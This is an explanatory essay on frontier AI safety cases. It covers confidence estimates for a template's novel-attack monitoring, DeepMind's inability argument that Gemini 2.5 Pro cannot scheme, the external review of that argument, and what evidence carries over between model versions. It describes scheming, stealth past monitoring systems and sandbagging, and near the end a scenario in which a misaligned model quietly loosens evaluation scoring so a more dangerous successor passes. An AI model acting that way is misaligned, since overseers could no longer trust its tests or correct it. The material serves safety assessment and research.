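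The template separates novel attacks from conventional ones because nobody can write tests for novel attacks in advance. Instead, the developer has to monitor for them and be ready to withdraw the model. Every attack is by definition either conventional or novel, so the division leaves none out. All the difficulty lies in showing that monitoring and withdrawal will work. Withdrawal can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because other people already have copies.

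### How much confidence the template can give

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to this template and expands the part about novel attacks, using invented details. The developer claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three activities have to happen in time: detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. The argument includes a side-claim that there is no delay between them.

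For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three subclaims confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. Even if the side-claim is certain, multiplying these gives 43% confidence that the developer would meet the deadline, and adding the doubts instead leaves 30%. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each component of a seven-component fragment to reach 95% for the whole fragment.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either formula for general use, and Barrett and colleagues note that several independent arguments for the same claim could give a better result. But a different formula wouldn't make the individual claims easier to support. One of these claims is that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day of learning that its safety case had failed. A successful rehearsal would provide only some evidence for this, because the company wouldn't lose any money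 by rehearsing.

One step in the same fragment cites a theory to infer that an AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, because no past attack of a new type has done so. The theory is hypothetical, like the fragment's other details. Anyone developing it would have to explain why attacks carried out without AI are a good guide to attacks that depend on AI. That explanation is the hardest part of the step, and citing a theory can obscure that it's missing.

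Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the probabilities less subjective. They had 50 instances of GPT-4o mini play experts, such as economists and policy analysts, who revised their estimates after seeing one another's answers. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the combined estimates were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. For seven of the template's eight defeaters, the estimated chance that the doubt was justified was between 62% and 73%. It was 19% for the eighth, that a model could scheme its way past the extra training.

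Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is fairly reproducible. But 50 instances of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent people. Good performance on general forecasting questions also doesn't show that the model can judge a safety case.

### Google DeepMind's case and its external review

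*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in 2025 by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents an inability argument about scheming for the company's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means that a model knows facts about itself and its surroundings, can use them, and looks for more.

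Let $H$ be the claim that a misaligned model causes severe harm, $A$ that it is as stealthy as the most capable humans, and $B$ that it has basic situational awareness. The argument has two premises:

$$H \Rightarrow (A \land B) \quad \text{and} \quad \neg A \lor \neg B.$$

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. DeepMind used tests on proxy tasks to support its claims about which abilities the model lacked.

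In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, looked for other routes to harm and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case hadn't established its conclusion.

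Some of the problems the reviewers found arose because the case was not fully instantiated. Its top claim was that "model X" in "deployment Y" "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". X and Y were still placeholders, although the evidence was about particular models. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident.

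DeepMind cited no external theories, but the reviewers pointed out that the first premise was an implicit theory. DeepMind supported it partly by arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage one. The reviewers found no threat modelling or worked examples to support this comparison.

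They offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything, because ordinary controls let the change through. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

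The CrowdStrike example is effective against the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The Knight Capital example is weaker, since the loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument was mainly about scheming. But a scheming model could presumably submit a similar faulty update and let it look like a mistake. This would take some stealth, but perhaps less than the most capable humans have.

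The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for arguing that the model lacked one ability *or* the other, and recommended showing that it lacked both. Lacking either one would rule out severe harm if such harm requires both abilities, but the reviewers' more important objection is that it may not. A model with no situational awareness could still do damage if somebody put the relevant facts in its instructions. Showing that both abilities are absent would make the case less dependent on the premise that severe harm requires both, which nobody has properly tested.

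The test evidence was also weaker than it looked. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task, which it could also fail to do because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests, on hiding the traces of an action and getting past a monitoring system, gave meaningful support. They judged the evidence moderately strong for the claim that the model did badly on these kinds of task, but weak for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried weighing the evidence with confirmation measures and found the discussion valuable, but considered the numbers too subjective to report in their main findings.

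Part of the difficulty was that the tests mainly covered the language model, while employees would use a larger system. The reviewers wrote their own description of that system, listing 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers. A model that learns nothing about its surroundings in one short test might learn about them in detail over many sessions if the system stores its notes.

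The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its case. Among them were the possibilities that the model was sandbagging and that people would supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future but, according to the review, neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. In Assurance 2.0, the top claim is unsupported when the risks from remaining doubts are neither estimated nor justified.

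Bloomfield is one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, and DeepMind hadn't written its case to follow that method, so some of the complaints are about form. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. They concluded that the case hadn't ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would cause it.

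The strongest finding is about the first premise, that scheming requires certain abilities, because it isn't specific to Gemini. Any developer could use this premise, and specialists could review it once for all of them. Instead, the six reviewers had to reconstruct and attack it as part of a review that took four person-months. If another company makes the same argument in different words, its reviewers may have to start again.

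### What carries over to the next model

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning, but the evidence in an inability argument may last only a few months. According to the reviewers, DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie this period to anything measurable. They also point out that developers are working to make such evidence obsolete. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people know make a model more useful, but could also help it to scheme.

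Someone who reuses a safety-case template can accidentally carry over old evidence. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Copying that claim into a safety case for a later model would repeat the Ariane 5 mistake of treating a fact about the old system as part of the reusable argument.

The table shows what a developer could probably carry over in two common situations.

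| Part of the case | New version of the model | Same model with new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the argument | Reuse | Reuse |
| Risk models | Recheck, because new abilities may make other attacks possible | Recheck, because the tools may do the same |
| Proxy tasks | Recheck that the model hasn't seen the answers in training | Recheck that they exercise the new tools |
| Scores of human volunteers | Reuse if the tasks are unchanged | Reuse if the tasks are unchanged |
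| The model's test scores | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests |
| Evidence against sandbagging | Repeat | Recheck |
| Claims about human oversight | Recheck, because people may trust the new version more | Recheck, because the model can now do more between human checks |

Repeating every test for every small update would be expensive. A developer could avoid some of this by leaving a margin. If $s$ is the model's last score, $g$ the largest gain that is plausible before the next round of tests, and $t$ the score at which the model becomes dangerous, the old result can stand in for new ones as long as

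$$s + g < t.$$

If a score of 40% is dangerous and the largest plausible gain is 15 percentage points, the developer would need a new argument once the model reached 25%. DeepMind seems to have intended a similar approach for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's policy is to assume that if a model stays below an "alert threshold", models developed before the next regular tests won't reach the critical level.

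This makes $g$ the most important number in the argument. Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking the trend across a family of models for signs of sudden jumps in ability. A theory of how quickly scores can rise would be very useful to developers, but it would have to cover new tools and scaffolds as well as new training. Past trends might also be a poor guide if developers changed their methods. Companies that build products on another company's model have even less control because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may update the model without telling them. They could ask for a fixed version, or at least notice of changes, so they know when to repeat their tests.

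Reusing the test software carries its own risk. The reviewers describe how a misaligned model that helped maintain the software might quietly loosen a scoring rule so that a more dangerous successor passes. They rated the plausibility of this kind of sabotage as low to moderate, but rising. A developer can reduce the risk by having people or separate tools check the scoring independently, and by running the software on a model that should fail.

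If a model can do the dangerous task, the inability argument fails, and repeating the tests won't change that. The developer then needs a different argument, perhaps that safeguards prevent the harm. The risk models would still be useful because they describe what the safeguards have to stop. The volunteers' scores would still show how much the model could help an attacker who got past the safeguards.
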